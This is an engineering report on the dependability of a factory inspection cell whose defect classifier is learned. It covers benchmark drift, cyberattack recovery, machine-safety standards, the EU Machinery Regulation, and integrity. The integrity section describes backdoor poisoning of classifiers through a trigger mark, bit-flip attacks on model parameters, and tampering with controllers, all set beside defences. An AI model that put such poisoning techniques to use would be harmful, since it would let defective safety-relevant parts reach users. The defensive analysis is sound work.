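Researchers compare inspection methods on shared sets of pictures called benchmarks. The best known is MVTec AD, from the machine-vision company MVTec. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025), a report by the organisers of an inspection competition, calls it "nearly perfectly solved". Methods for this benchmark learn only from pictures of good items and flag whatever looks different. The inspection cell's classifier instead learned from labelled examples of good and defective items. Both approaches can fail when the pictures change.

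*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to MVTec AD, with more than 8,000 pictures of eight kinds of object. Some of the objects are transparent or overlap, and some of the defects are extremely small. The best methods tested averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how well a method's markings cover the real defects while false markings stay under a set limit.

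The new benchmark also allows a controlled test of lighting. MVTec supplies two sets of test pictures of the same scenes, one under regular lighting and one under varied lighting, and keeps the correct answers for both private. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on both sets using the F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that belong to a defect with the share of defect pixels that the method marks.

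| Method | F1, regular lighting | F1, varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |
| ISVL, the best of the 2025 competition | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |

The change of lighting lowered the scores of the two leading methods by two or three points and EfficientAD's score by about half. To prepare for such changes, SuperADD randomly brightens or darkens its reference pictures by up to 20%, which helps only with changes that its designers foresaw. Its average score would be of little use to a factory that makes cans, because results differ widely between objects. Its score fell from 88.5% to 86.1% on fabric and from 11.6% to 0.4% on cans.

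These scores are not error rates for whole parts, because a method loses points for marking only half of a scratch, even though a robot acting on the result would still remove the part. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) give a figure closer to what a factory needs. They retrained INP-Former, a leading method, on the new benchmark and measured how well it ranked defective pictures above good ones. It scored 99.7% on the old benchmark and 63.4% on the new one; guessing would score 50%.

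The results also show that settings chosen on an easy benchmark can be wrong for a harder one. INP-Former summarises the normal appearance of each image in a few "prototypes", six by default. On the new benchmark's private sets, six prototypes gave AU-PRO scores of 34.5% under regular lighting and 28.5% under varied lighting. A single prototype scored higher under both, with 37.1% and 34.0%, and its score fell less when the lighting changed.

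Drift explains only part of the fall from 99.7% to 63.4%, because the new objects and defects are also harder. *SPARC* (2026) makes this point about the older method PatchCore, which scored 92.7% on the old benchmark and 53.8% on the new one, measured by a lenient version of AU-PRO. It adds that comparisons within a single benchmark still confirm substantial losses from unfamiliar lighting and camera angles. In the SuperADD comparison, the best methods lose a few points to lighting, and the harder objects seem to account for most of the rest of the fall.

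Other datasets also suggest that benchmark scores overstate how well inspection methods perform. According to *ISP-AD*, which presents images from a screen-printing factory, most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions. On *Kaputt* (2025), whose items vary widely in type and position, methods that work well on the older MVTec benchmark ranked a defective image above a good one no more than 57% of the time. Buyers therefore have good reason to insist on a test on the factory's own operational profile, which none of these scores can replace.

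### Resilience as recovery time

A cyberattack can make a factory unavailable without damaging any machines. Babiceanu and Seker define resilience as recovery within an acceptable time and describe several ways to measure it. An engineer can record how long recovery takes, how far performance falls, or the total performance lost between the attack and the recovery. The total is the most informative because it is lower for a factory that returns to half speed in a day and full speed in a month than for one that stands still for the whole month.

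They tested these ideas in a simulation of two manufacturing organisations joined by a network. In a denial-of-service attack, the simulated attacker flooded parts of the system with traffic, so data packets arrived late or not at all. Once the system detected the attack, it sent packets along less crowded routes. In the first set of 100 runs, the attacks hit the networks inside the two organisations. In the second set, attacks of equal strength and duration hit the larger network between them. Performance fell further in the first set and did not fully recover before the simulation ended.

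Babiceanu and Seker conclude that rerouting works better in a network with more nodes. In their model, each node inside an organisation had three links, while each node at the edge of the larger network had six. The explanation is plausible, but the two networks differed in layout as well as size, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of size. It also measured the flow of data rather than the output of parts, which may still depend on a single paint shop even when data has many spare routes.

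Rerouting also does not help when the owner switches everything off. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) announced a cyber incident on 2 September 2025. JLR reports that it first shut down all of its global systems, then restarted production in phases from 8 October (JLR, 2025), and that production returned to normal in mid-November (JLR, 2026). The factories stood still for about five weeks and took roughly another five to recover. If output rose steadily during the recovery, JLR lost the equivalent of nearly eight weeks of production.

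JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes the shutdown as precautionary. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber incidents by their economic damage, thought the decision suggested at least a significant risk of attackers reaching the operational technology. It added that the restart in early October made serious damage there unlikely. On this evidence, most of the repair time went into making sure systems were safe to turn back on. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now believe Russian hackers were behind the attack, for which a loose group of cybercriminals had at first claimed responsibility. None of these accounts attributes the attack to a learned component.

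The cost of the incident depends on whose losses are counted. JLR recorded £196 million of related costs in the quarter to September and £64 million in the next quarter. The £260 million total excludes lost profit on cars it did not build. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the loss to the British economy at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations. It estimated JLR's own loss at £108 million for each week its British plants were idle.

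That estimate comes from an October 2025 model and now looks somewhat high. The model assumed that production would rise in a straight line to its full level in early January 2026, about seven weeks later than JLR says it did. At £108 million a week, the difference is worth roughly £400 million to JLR alone, not counting the catch-up production that the model also included.

Sales took longer to recover than production. JLR (2025) reported selling 66,165 vehicles to dealers in the quarter of the shutdown, 24.2% fewer than a year earlier. In the following quarter, when the factories were running again, JLR (2026) recorded a larger fall of 43.3%, partly because new cars take time to reach distant markets. Sales to dealers then rose by 61.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to JLR (2026). Annual revenue fell by 20.9% to £22.9 billion, which JLR (2026) attributed to the attack, American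 tariffs, a difficult Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models.

The inspection cell, running day and night, would take about five years to lose as much time to four-hour repairs as JLR's factories lost in their 36-day stop. The availability formula is little help in predicting a stop like this, because it needs an average time between failures, and few factories have had enough serious attacks to calculate one.

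Recovery time is easier to study in advance. The owner of the inspection cell could disconnect it from the network one weekend, restore the classifier and the controllers' programs from offline copies, and measure the time until the cell correctly sorts a tray of known parts.

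## Safety

Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for people and the environment. It differs from reliability because a machine can fail without hurting anyone, or hurt someone while doing its job perfectly. Safety also differs from availability. While Jaguar Land Rover's factories were shut down in September 2025, their availability was zero, but their robots posed little danger to anyone.

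Suppose the robot in the inspection cell stops whenever its sensors detect anything unusual, such as a shadow or a passing trolley. It stops 30 times a shift and never touches anyone, so it is safe but unreliable. Now suppose an engineer has programmed the arm to swing through the spot where the operator stands to empty the reject bin, with no check for people. If the arm makes that movement on time for years, it is highly reliable, because it does exactly what its specification requires, but it is unsafe. Better maintenance would make it more likely to be moving when someone is in the way.

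Stopping is safe for most factory robots, so their designers can trade reliability for safety. Some other machines are dangerous when they stop. For example, a crane that holds steel plates with an electromagnet drops them if the current fails, so its safety depends on its reliability.

### Worker safety and product safety

Zahid, Bucaioni and Flammini (2024), in *Model-based Trustworthiness Evaluation of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, describe dangers to both factory workers and product users. A collaborative robot could injure or kill a co-worker, and a cyberattack that alters the production process could lead to faulty parts that make the final product hazardous.

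In the inspection cell, the safety controller protects the operator, and the classifier protects the people who later use the parts. If the parts are for car brakes and one in 100 missed defects would eventually cause a brake failure, the cell lets through one such part every 500 hours, even if no one on the factory floor is ever hurt. Protecting the operator can also put those users at risk. If the safety controller stops the robot but not the belt, parts go past unsorted, including an average of one defective part every six minutes.

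Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU's rules on AI and machinery, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations" do not count. A classifier that inspects bottle caps is clearly outside the definition. One that inspects brake parts is harder to place, because part of its purpose is to keep dangerous parts off the road.

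The methods below were developed mainly to protect people near the machine, so a factory that follows all of them can still ship unsafe products, such as cracked brake parts.

### Hazard analysis

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. A fence around a robot protects people without a control system, but a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it needs a working switch, controller and brake.

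Making a machine safe starts with a hazard analysis. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out the steps. The manufacturer determines the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards and estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to remove it through the design, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about any remaining risk.

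For the inspection cell, foreseeable misuse would include reaching over the belt to recover a part the robot has dropped. One hazard is that the arm could crush a hand against the conveyor's frame. The designer can widen the gap between the arm and the frame, but the robot still has to reach the belt, so some risk remains. The safety controller reduces this risk by stopping the arm when a laser scanner detects someone nearby. Stopping the arm is a safety function because the risk would rise if it failed.

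The designer must then decide how dependable the safety function has to be. ISO 13849, the international standard for safety-related control systems in machinery, provides a decision tree based on the severity of the injury, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. For example, an operator might reach into the cell six times an hour, where the arm could crush her hand but moves slowly enough for her to pull away. The injury is serious, the exposure is frequent, and the harm is avoidable, so the safety function needs performance level d, the second highest of five. If the arm were too fast to avoid, it would need level e. The method is quick but crude, since two engineers who disagree about whether she could pull away would design to failure-rate targets that differ by a factor of ten.

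### Integrity and performance levels

The performance levels in ISO 13849 run from a to e. IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions in frequent or continuous use, both standards define their levels by the average rate of dangerous failures.

| Performance level (ISO 13849) | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them | Corresponding SIL (IEC 61508) |
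|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

SIL 4 covers rates ten times lower again, and machinery rarely needs it. IEC 61508 has a separate scale for functions that a plant needs less than once a year, such as closing an emergency shutdown valve. This scale is based on the probability that the function fails when needed, which for SIL 2 is between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

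A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone. If the scanner breaks in a way that stops the robot, the failure is safe and does not count towards the rate. An oversensitive scanner that repeatedly halts production can therefore still reach level e.

Engineers can reach these rates with imperfect parts by using redundancy and regular testing. Suppose the safety controller has two separate channels, either of which can stop the robot, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average. If the controller tests both channels at the start of every eight-hour shift, the chance that both fail independently in the same shift is (8 × 10⁻⁵)², or about one in 160 million, which is roughly one double failure in 1.25 billion hours. But a voltage surge or a shared design flaw might disable both channels together. If only 2% of failures are of this kind, the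 controller fails dangerously about once in 5 million hours, 250 times as often as it would from independent failures alone. It still reaches level d, but shared causes account for nearly all of the risk.

These calculations apply to random hardware failures, which are caused by wear or chance defects. The standards handle mistakes in specifications and software differently. IEC 61508 calls for stricter methods of writing, reviewing and testing software at higher integrity levels, and does not assign ordinary software a failure rate.

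### Speed and force limits for robots near people

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation. The new edition explicitly states functional safety requirements that the 2011 edition left largely implicit. It also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is safe on its own can become dangerous when fitted with a tool such as a knife.

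An installation can protect people by keeping the robot at a distance. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, the controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. Safety calculations usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a person covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers up to 0.25 metres if it brakes evenly. The controller must therefore trigger a stop while the person and the arm are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus an allowance for sensor error. If a learned detector took an extra 0.3 seconds to process each picture, the distance would grow to 1.67 metres, and the robot would stop more often for people who were just walking past.

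Alternatively, the installation can allow contact but limit its force. The 2025 edition incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification with limits for each part of the body. When the robot presses someone against a fixed object, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest or hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face. Except on the head, the limits double for a brief bump from which the person can recoil. Pressure has separate limits because a force that is harmless from a padded surface can cut if it comes from a sharp casting.

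A force limit F can be converted into a speed limit v. The specification treats the body as a spring of stiffness k and requires that it absorb the energy of the collision without exceeding F:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m(body) + 1/m(robot)

For the chest, F is 280 newtons in a brief bump, k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the body's effective mass is 40 kilograms. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms and the limit is 0.63 metres per second. A heavier robot has to move more slowly. The formula does not depend on how the robot chooses its movements, so it works equally well when a learned component chooses them, as long as something else enforces the speed limit.

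### Why learned components fit badly

The factory could replace the inspection cell's laser scanner with a camera and a learned person detector. This might be useful because the scanner cannot distinguish a person from a trolley and stops the cell for both. The detector would then be part of a safety function and would need to reach level d.

The designer would struggle to specify what the detector has to do. "Detect every person" does not describe how people will appear in the pictures, where some will be kneeling, carrying sheet metal or visible only as an arm above the conveyor. As with the classifier, the training pictures have to take the place of a full specification. If they include too few kneeling people, no one can discover this by reading the detector's parameters.

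The detector's failures are also systematic. A worn relay fails at an unpredictable time, but a detector with fixed parameters that misses a kneeling person in a certain light will miss her every time it receives the same image. Its failure rate, like the classifier's miss rate, therefore depends on the mix of images it receives and can change if, for example, the workers get new overalls.

Redundancy helps much less with systematic failures. If two learned detectors share half of their misses, which is plausible when their training data is similar, adding the second only halves the miss rate. A laser scanner or pressure mat alongside the camera would help more, because it would fail for different reasons.

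Research offers little guidance on how such failures affect whole production systems. In *Trustworthiness-Related Risks in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Production Systems*, Zahid, Bucaioni and Flammini reviewed 46 articles, selected from 972 published between 2010 and January 2023. They concluded that very few studies dealt with the AI part of these systems. Most concerned weaknesses in platforms, networks or management.

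### Testing for three million hours

If an engineer cannot verify the detector by reading it, she can try to establish its failure rate through testing. The upper limit for level d is one dangerous failure in a million hours. The reasoning is the same as in the test with 149 defective parts, with hours in place of parts. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ, the chance of t failure-free hours at a constant rate λ must be only 5%:

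e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = 3.0/λ

For a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, t is about 3 million hours, so a single machine would have to run continuously for about 342 years without one. A hundred identical machines could finish in under three and a half years, but level e would take ten times as long.

One dangerous failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. In practice the total would probably be higher, because the engineers would retrain the detector to fix the problem, and strictly speaking the test would then have to start again.

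The hours also count only if people enter the cell as often, and in the same ways, as they will in use. At six entries an hour, 3 million hours contain 18 million entries, and the detector would have to catch every one. If it missed 2% of entries, the same rate at which the cell's classifier misses defects, it would fail about once a shift.

Simulation and recorded video can supply entries much faster. But a simulator covers only the situations its designers thought to include, and engineers who keep adjusting a detector until it passes on the same recordings learn less from each pass. Both methods are good for finding failures, but they provide much weaker evidence that failures happen less than once in a million hours.

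### Monitors, restricted conditions and new standards

The usual solution is to avoid relying on the learned component for safety. Engineers add a simple monitor that they can verify by conventional methods and that can overrule the learned component. The safety controller in the original inspection cell is such a monitor.

A monitor greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose a learned planner sends a robot arm towards a person once every 1,000 hours. If the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those movements, the arm reaches someone once every million hours. Engineers could establish the planner's failure rate with 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months on one machine, as long as the monitor does not tend to fail in the same situations as the planner. They would establish the monitor's miss rate mostly by analysis, since the monitor is simple enough to specify.

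The monitor can protect only against dangers it can measure. A laser scanner measures distance, so it cannot detect that the robot is holding a part with a sharp edge or prevent cracked parts from reaching customers. It also stops the robot for trolleys, which the learned detector was supposed to avoid. When the safety function requires telling a person from an object, no simple monitor can perform it, and designers have to accept the extra stops or find other evidence that the detector is safe. An intruder who could rewrite the monitor's program could remove the protection.

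Designers can also restrict the conditions in which the learned component operates, such as by fixing the lighting, requiring orange vests, capping the arm's speed and switching the detector off when the camera's picture is too dark. This shortens the list of situations they have to specify and test, but it does not reduce the number of failure-free hours needed within those conditions. Someone must also notice when the conditions no longer hold, which is hard for conditions that nobody thought to list. Designers can easily anticipate a visitor without a vest, but they may overlook a polished steel plate that reflects the operator into the wrong part of the picture.

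Standards bodies have started to address learned safety functions. According to IBF Solutions, a company that sells software for machine-safety compliance, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 provided the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI. The report grades uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function, from a learned component that makes the safety decision to one that cannot influence it. It also sorts AI techniques into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional measures, and those for which no adequate measures are known.

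The report contains guidance but no binding requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify that a detector complies with it. It also gives no way to assign a learned detector to level d without the evidence described above. ISO and IEC designed its successor, the three-part specification TS 22440, to add requirements, further guidance and worked examples. Requirements would make assessments more consistent, but a detector could meet every development requirement and still have an unknown failure rate.

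For machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) relates machine learning to ISO 12100, the basic standard for risk assessment. IBF Solutions reports that the draft revision of ISO 12100 includes the contents of ISO/TR 22100-5 and covers unintended changes in the behaviour of AI. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France argued that the same draft would allow alternatives to fixed and interlocking guards where the Machinery Regulation requires physical barriers.

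### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It includes specific rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". These functions fall under Part A of its first annex, which lists six categories that, according to the European Parliament's summary, must be assessed by a third party. The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to check products. If the learned safety function is built into a larger machine, the notified body assesses only the safety function.

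The European Union also sets requirements for the design of control systems in self-evolving machines:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Its software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year in case an authority asks for it.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
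- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while it is learning.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand.

In effect, these requirements restrict operating conditions and provide a record for investigators. A simple monitor could enforce the limits on movement space, but the Regulation sets no maximum failure rate for learned safety functions. It leaves the amount of evidence required largely to standards and the notified body's judgment.

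It is also unclear which systems count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the Regulation does not define the term. It could mean only systems that keep learning after installation, or it could include systems that are trained beforehand and then stay fixed. Most learned components in factories, including the classifier in the inspection cell, are of the fixed kind.

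Under the narrow reading, a fixed person detector would fall under Part B of the annex, which lists devices that detect people. Manufacturers can certify Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet its requirements, and if those standards cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reported in August that no harmonised standards under the Regulation dealt with AI. For now, a learned person detector would therefore probably need a notified body under either reading. The definition will matter more once harmonised standards cover AI.

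The question does not arise for the inspection cell as originally designed, because its classifier is not used to protect people near the machine and its safety controller has no learned component. The same may be true of many other machines. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), reports the British government's view that relatively few machines are likely to meet the EU's threshold for high-risk AI at present. The government based this view on discussions with industry, not on a count of machines.

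As of early December 2026, the Regulation is in force, but most of its requirements do not yet apply and several documents that manufacturers need are missing. In April, the European Commission was finishing a review of about 670 machinery standards and expected to attach restrictions to those that did not cover new requirements such as AI safety. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but a product that falls under the new AI requirements may need a supplementary certificate.

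The Commission is also preparing a legally non-binding guide to the Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November, including those on cybersecurity and vibration. The editorial group had not fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. The rules' central term therefore still has no official explanation, and manufacturers have weeks left to prepare.

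*Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* urged the Commission to postpone the assessment procedures for learned safety functions by at least 24 months, but the law of July 2026 did not postpone them. The article that amends the machinery rules, reprinted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, changes neither the January 2027 date nor the list of categories.

That law did change the source of the remaining requirements for AI in machinery. Machinery had been due to come directly under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. According to IBF Solutions, the EU recognised the first of these, on quality management, in October 2026.

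Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change temporarily leaves learned safety functions without equivalent AI-specific rules. This is true of data governance and quality management, which the Machinery Regulation does not yet cover for AI. But the objection understates what will apply from January, including third-party assessment and the duty to record safety decisions. Keeping machinery under the AI Act would not have brought the Act's rules into effect sooner, because the European Union also postponed its rules for AI in regulated products to the same date in August 2028.

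## Integrity

Avižienis and colleagues define integrity as the absence of improper alterations to a system's state. That state includes the system's computation, communication and stored information, the connections between its parts, and its physical condition.

In security, integrity is grouped with confidentiality and availability, and usually has the narrower sense mentioned earlier, the absence of unauthorised changes to data. Rožanec and colleagues may mean this, since their introduction mentions protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

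The two senses differ most when there is no intruder, or when the intruder leaves the data alone.

| Event in the inspection cell | Improper alteration of the system | Unauthorised change to data |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder raises the rejection threshold | Yes | Yes |
| A technician with full access loads last year's classifier by mistake | Yes | No |
| A forklift knocks the camera out of line | Yes | No |
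| An intruder stops the cell from receiving a correct update | Yes | No |

The last row follows from a remark by Avižienis and colleagues that improper alterations include actions that prevent correct upgrades. An intruder can therefore damage the cell's integrity by blocking an upgrade, without changing any stored file.

The wider sense of integrity, which includes physical damage, suits a factory better, because a customer who receives a cracked brake part is in the same danger whether the cause was a stolen password or a technician's mistake. However, it makes a lamp dimming with age both a loss of integrity and a threat to reliability, so an auditor could count the same fault twice. The narrower sense is also more convenient for a security team, which is responsible for intruders but not for forklift accidents.

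Avižienis and colleagues observe that nearly every application needs some integrity, whereas the need for reliability, safety and confidentiality varies. A likely reason is that test results apply only to the version of the system that engineers tested. If someone changes the cell's classifier after testing, its measured miss rate of 2% may no longer be accurate.

### What people can alter in a factory

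A controller acts on the readings it receives, so a false reading can cause harm even when the controller's program is correct. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that showed operators at an Iranian enrichment plant normal-looking readings while it damaged the centrifuges. In an inspection cell where a classifier checks camera images for defects, an intruder could get defective parts through by replacing the live images with old images of good parts, without altering the classifier.

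An attacker can "poison" a machine-learning model by adding misleading examples to its training data. For instance, someone might add pictures of cracked parts that carry a small mark and label them all good, so that the classifier learns to pass any part with the mark. Ordinary test pictures don't contain the mark, so the classifier's measured error rates would look normal. In 2020, Kang Liu and colleagues at New York University demonstrated this kind of attack in a laboratory experiment on a chip-design tool, a neural network that checks layouts for shapes likely to print badly. The network performed normally on clean layouts but overlooked bad shapes when a chosen trigger shape appeared beside them.

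An attacker with access to a trained model can alter its parameters directly, without any training data. In 2019, Adnan Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan changed 13 chosen bits out of the 93 million in an image classifier, and its accuracy fell from about 70% to 0.1%. Changing 100 bits at random lowered it by less than one percentage point. The effect of accidental bit errors is therefore a poor guide to the damage a deliberate change can do. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would avoid so large a drop, which any operator would notice.

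A 3D printer builds a part in thin layers from a digital design. In *dr0wned*, Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016) carried out a complete attack on a printer owner who was making a replacement propeller for a small drone. They altered the design file remotely, and the printed propeller broke in flight and brought down the drone. They also describe slower sabotage, in which a part survives normal loads at first but wears out sooner than intended, a defect that a test on the day of manufacture could easily miss.

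Weak handling of files makes such attacks easier. *A Survey on Limitation, Security and Privacy Issues on Additive Manufacturing* (2021) cites research finding that designers usually send files by email or USB stick, generally without security measures. A printed part also depends on settings that the design file does not contain, such as print orientation, which an attacker could change while leaving the file intact. Steven Zeltmann and colleagues at New York University printed plastic test pieces in different orientations. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *NYU Researchers Report Cybersecurity Risks in 3D Printing* states that orientation changed a piece's strength by as much as 25%.

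Zeltmann's team also placed defects smaller than a millimetre inside some pieces, and an ultrasonic scan did not detect them. *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing* (2017) cites the experiment as evidence that such contamination weakens parts. That overstates the result, because the pieces with defects were about as strong as those without. The team was concerned that defects of this size might matter as the material ages or in parts that work under heat and pressure. The finding about orientation is stronger evidence of a threat.

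**Controller programs.** *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies, reports that hackers linked to Iran have disrupted PLCs in water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. At one site, the hackers kept the logic that ran the process but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. They also disabled shutdown and alarm logic and manipulated the data on operators' screens. Some victims lost money. The controllers came from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens, whose products are also common in factories.

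In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install their own code, which researchers later named Triton. In August, the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut part of the plant down. Nobody was hurt. Investigators thought the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident, so a more careful attack might have left the plant running without protection. The safety system had also shut down in June, but those who investigated that shutdown did not find the intruders.

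The performance levels for safety functions do not cover tampering with a controller's program, because their failure rates describe random hardware failures. An intruder who can rewrite the program can choose when to disable the controller. Redundancy does not prevent this if the intruder loads the new program onto both channels.

### An alteration that leaves availability unchanged

Suppose an intruder changes the inspection cell's classifier so that it misses 40% of defective parts instead of 2%, but still rejects good parts at the same rate. Ten defective parts still arrive every hour, so four now pass inspection every hour instead of one every five hours.

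| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts passed | 0.2 an hour | 4 an hour |
| Parts rejected in an eight-hour shift | 118 | 88 |
| Availability | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Recorded quality | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Overall equipment effectiveness | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Availability stays at 98.0% because the cell breaks down as often as before and takes as long to repair. The chance of completing a shift without a breakdown is also unchanged, at 96.1%. Recorded quality and overall equipment effectiveness rise, as they did in the earlier example where an intruder made the classifier pass every part.

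This partial change is harder to notice. An operator would wonder about an empty reject bin within an hour or so, but here the bin still receives 11 parts an hour instead of 15.

### Signatures, attestation and provenance

A digital signature lets a machine check whether a file has changed. After testing the classifier, an engineer runs its file through a hash function, which produces a short string that changes if even one bit of the file does. She signs the string with a private key. Before the cell loads the classifier, it computes the string again and checks the signature against it with the matching public key. If an intruder has altered a single parameter, the check fails and the cell can reject the file.

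A valid signature proves that the model is unchanged since someone with the key signed it, but not that the model was sound at that point. If an attacker had already poisoned the training data, the engineer would sign a poisoned classifier and the manufacturing cell would accept it. Older versions of the classifier also have valid signatures, so the cell needs a separate rule against loading them. An attacker who steals the key can sign any model, and the cell would accept that too.

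Signatures protect only the signed file. Belikovetsky and colleagues point out that an attacker can sabotage a printed part through the design file, the printer's settings or software, or the data sent to the printer. A factory that signs its designs but leaves the print orientation to an unprotected settings menu is protected against only one of these kinds of attack.

Hardware attestation lets an owner check remotely whether a controller started with approved software. As the controller starts, a security chip records a hash of each program it loads. Another computer can then request the record, and the chip signs its reply together with a random number chosen for that request, so an intruder cannot pass off an old reply as a new one. The record usually covers only what the controller loaded at the start, so it would still match if an attacker later changed a few of the classifier's parameters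 in memory. Attestation also does not detect physical faults such as a greasy lens or a dim lamp.

Data provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed it. For each training picture, the factory might store the camera, the date, the person who labelled it and any later edits. If the owner discovers that an intruder controlled one camera in March, engineers can remove that camera's March pictures and retrain the classifier. Without the record, they might have to discard the whole collection. But provenance does not guarantee that a label is right. If an employee deliberately labels cracked parts as good, the record of who labelled them can be complete and accurate, but it helps only after someone becomes suspicious.

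The FBI and its partners advise owners to take simple precautions, such as disconnecting PLCs from the public internet and, on Rockwell controllers, leaving a physical switch in the "run" position. A remote intruder cannot turn the switch. Technicians must also walk to the controller to update its program, which is inconvenient in a large plant but gives others a chance to ask what the update is for.

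Attackers can target any of these measures. Avižienis and colleagues note that the mechanisms that protect a system need protection against the faults that might affect them. If the program that checks the classifier's signature runs on the same computer as the classifier, an intruder with full control of that computer can replace both. The check protects better if it runs on separate hardware, or in a chip whose code no one can change over the network.

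### Detection rate and time to detection

Integrity is hard to measure because an auditor can count only the alterations that someone has found. A factory with no recorded alterations may be secure, or its checks may have missed some. Engineers therefore measure how well their checks work, usually by making alterations on purpose and recording what share the checks detect and how long detection takes.

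Parts with known defects are a good test of the inspection cell because they exercise the whole system, including the lamp, the camera, the classifier and the robot. Suppose the supervisor sends ten such parts through at the start of each shift and investigates if the cell misses two or more. The altered classifier, which misses 40% of defects, would fail this test 95% of the time. The original classifier would fail it by chance in about one shift in 60, so false alarms would be rare enough for the supervisor to investigate each one.

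The test works only if the intruder has not prepared for it. A classifier poisoned to pass marked parts would still catch all ten unmarked ones. If the supervisor used the same ten parts every day, the intruder could alter the classifier to recognise them. Changing the parts regularly and running the test at irregular times would make this harder.

Counting rejects takes longer to reveal the change. If the supervisor investigates whenever the cell rejects 90 parts or fewer in a shift, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 200 shifts. The altered cell would trigger the alarm in about 63% of shifts, so the supervisor would detect the change after 1.6 shifts, or 13 hours, on average. By then about 50 defective parts would have left the cell.

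The longer an alteration goes undetected, the more damage it does. If the alteration went unnoticed for two months, roughly the interval between the two shutdowns in Saudi Arabia, a cell running day and night would pass about 5,600 defective parts, compared with about 280 under the original classifier. A check that finds 80% of alterations within an hour may therefore be more useful than one that finds 95% after a month.

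Researchers have also tried to detect alterations from physical side effects. A 3D printer's motors make different sounds as they move along different axes, so printing a changed design sounds different. *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing* reports that Chhetri and colleagues (2016) used sound to detect 77.45% of altered prints. *Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing using Digital Audio Signing* (2017) adds signatures, so that a printer's owner can compare the sound of each print with a signed record. This has an advantage over signing the design file because the sound depends on what the printer does, but the record is reliable only if the print it came from was correct.

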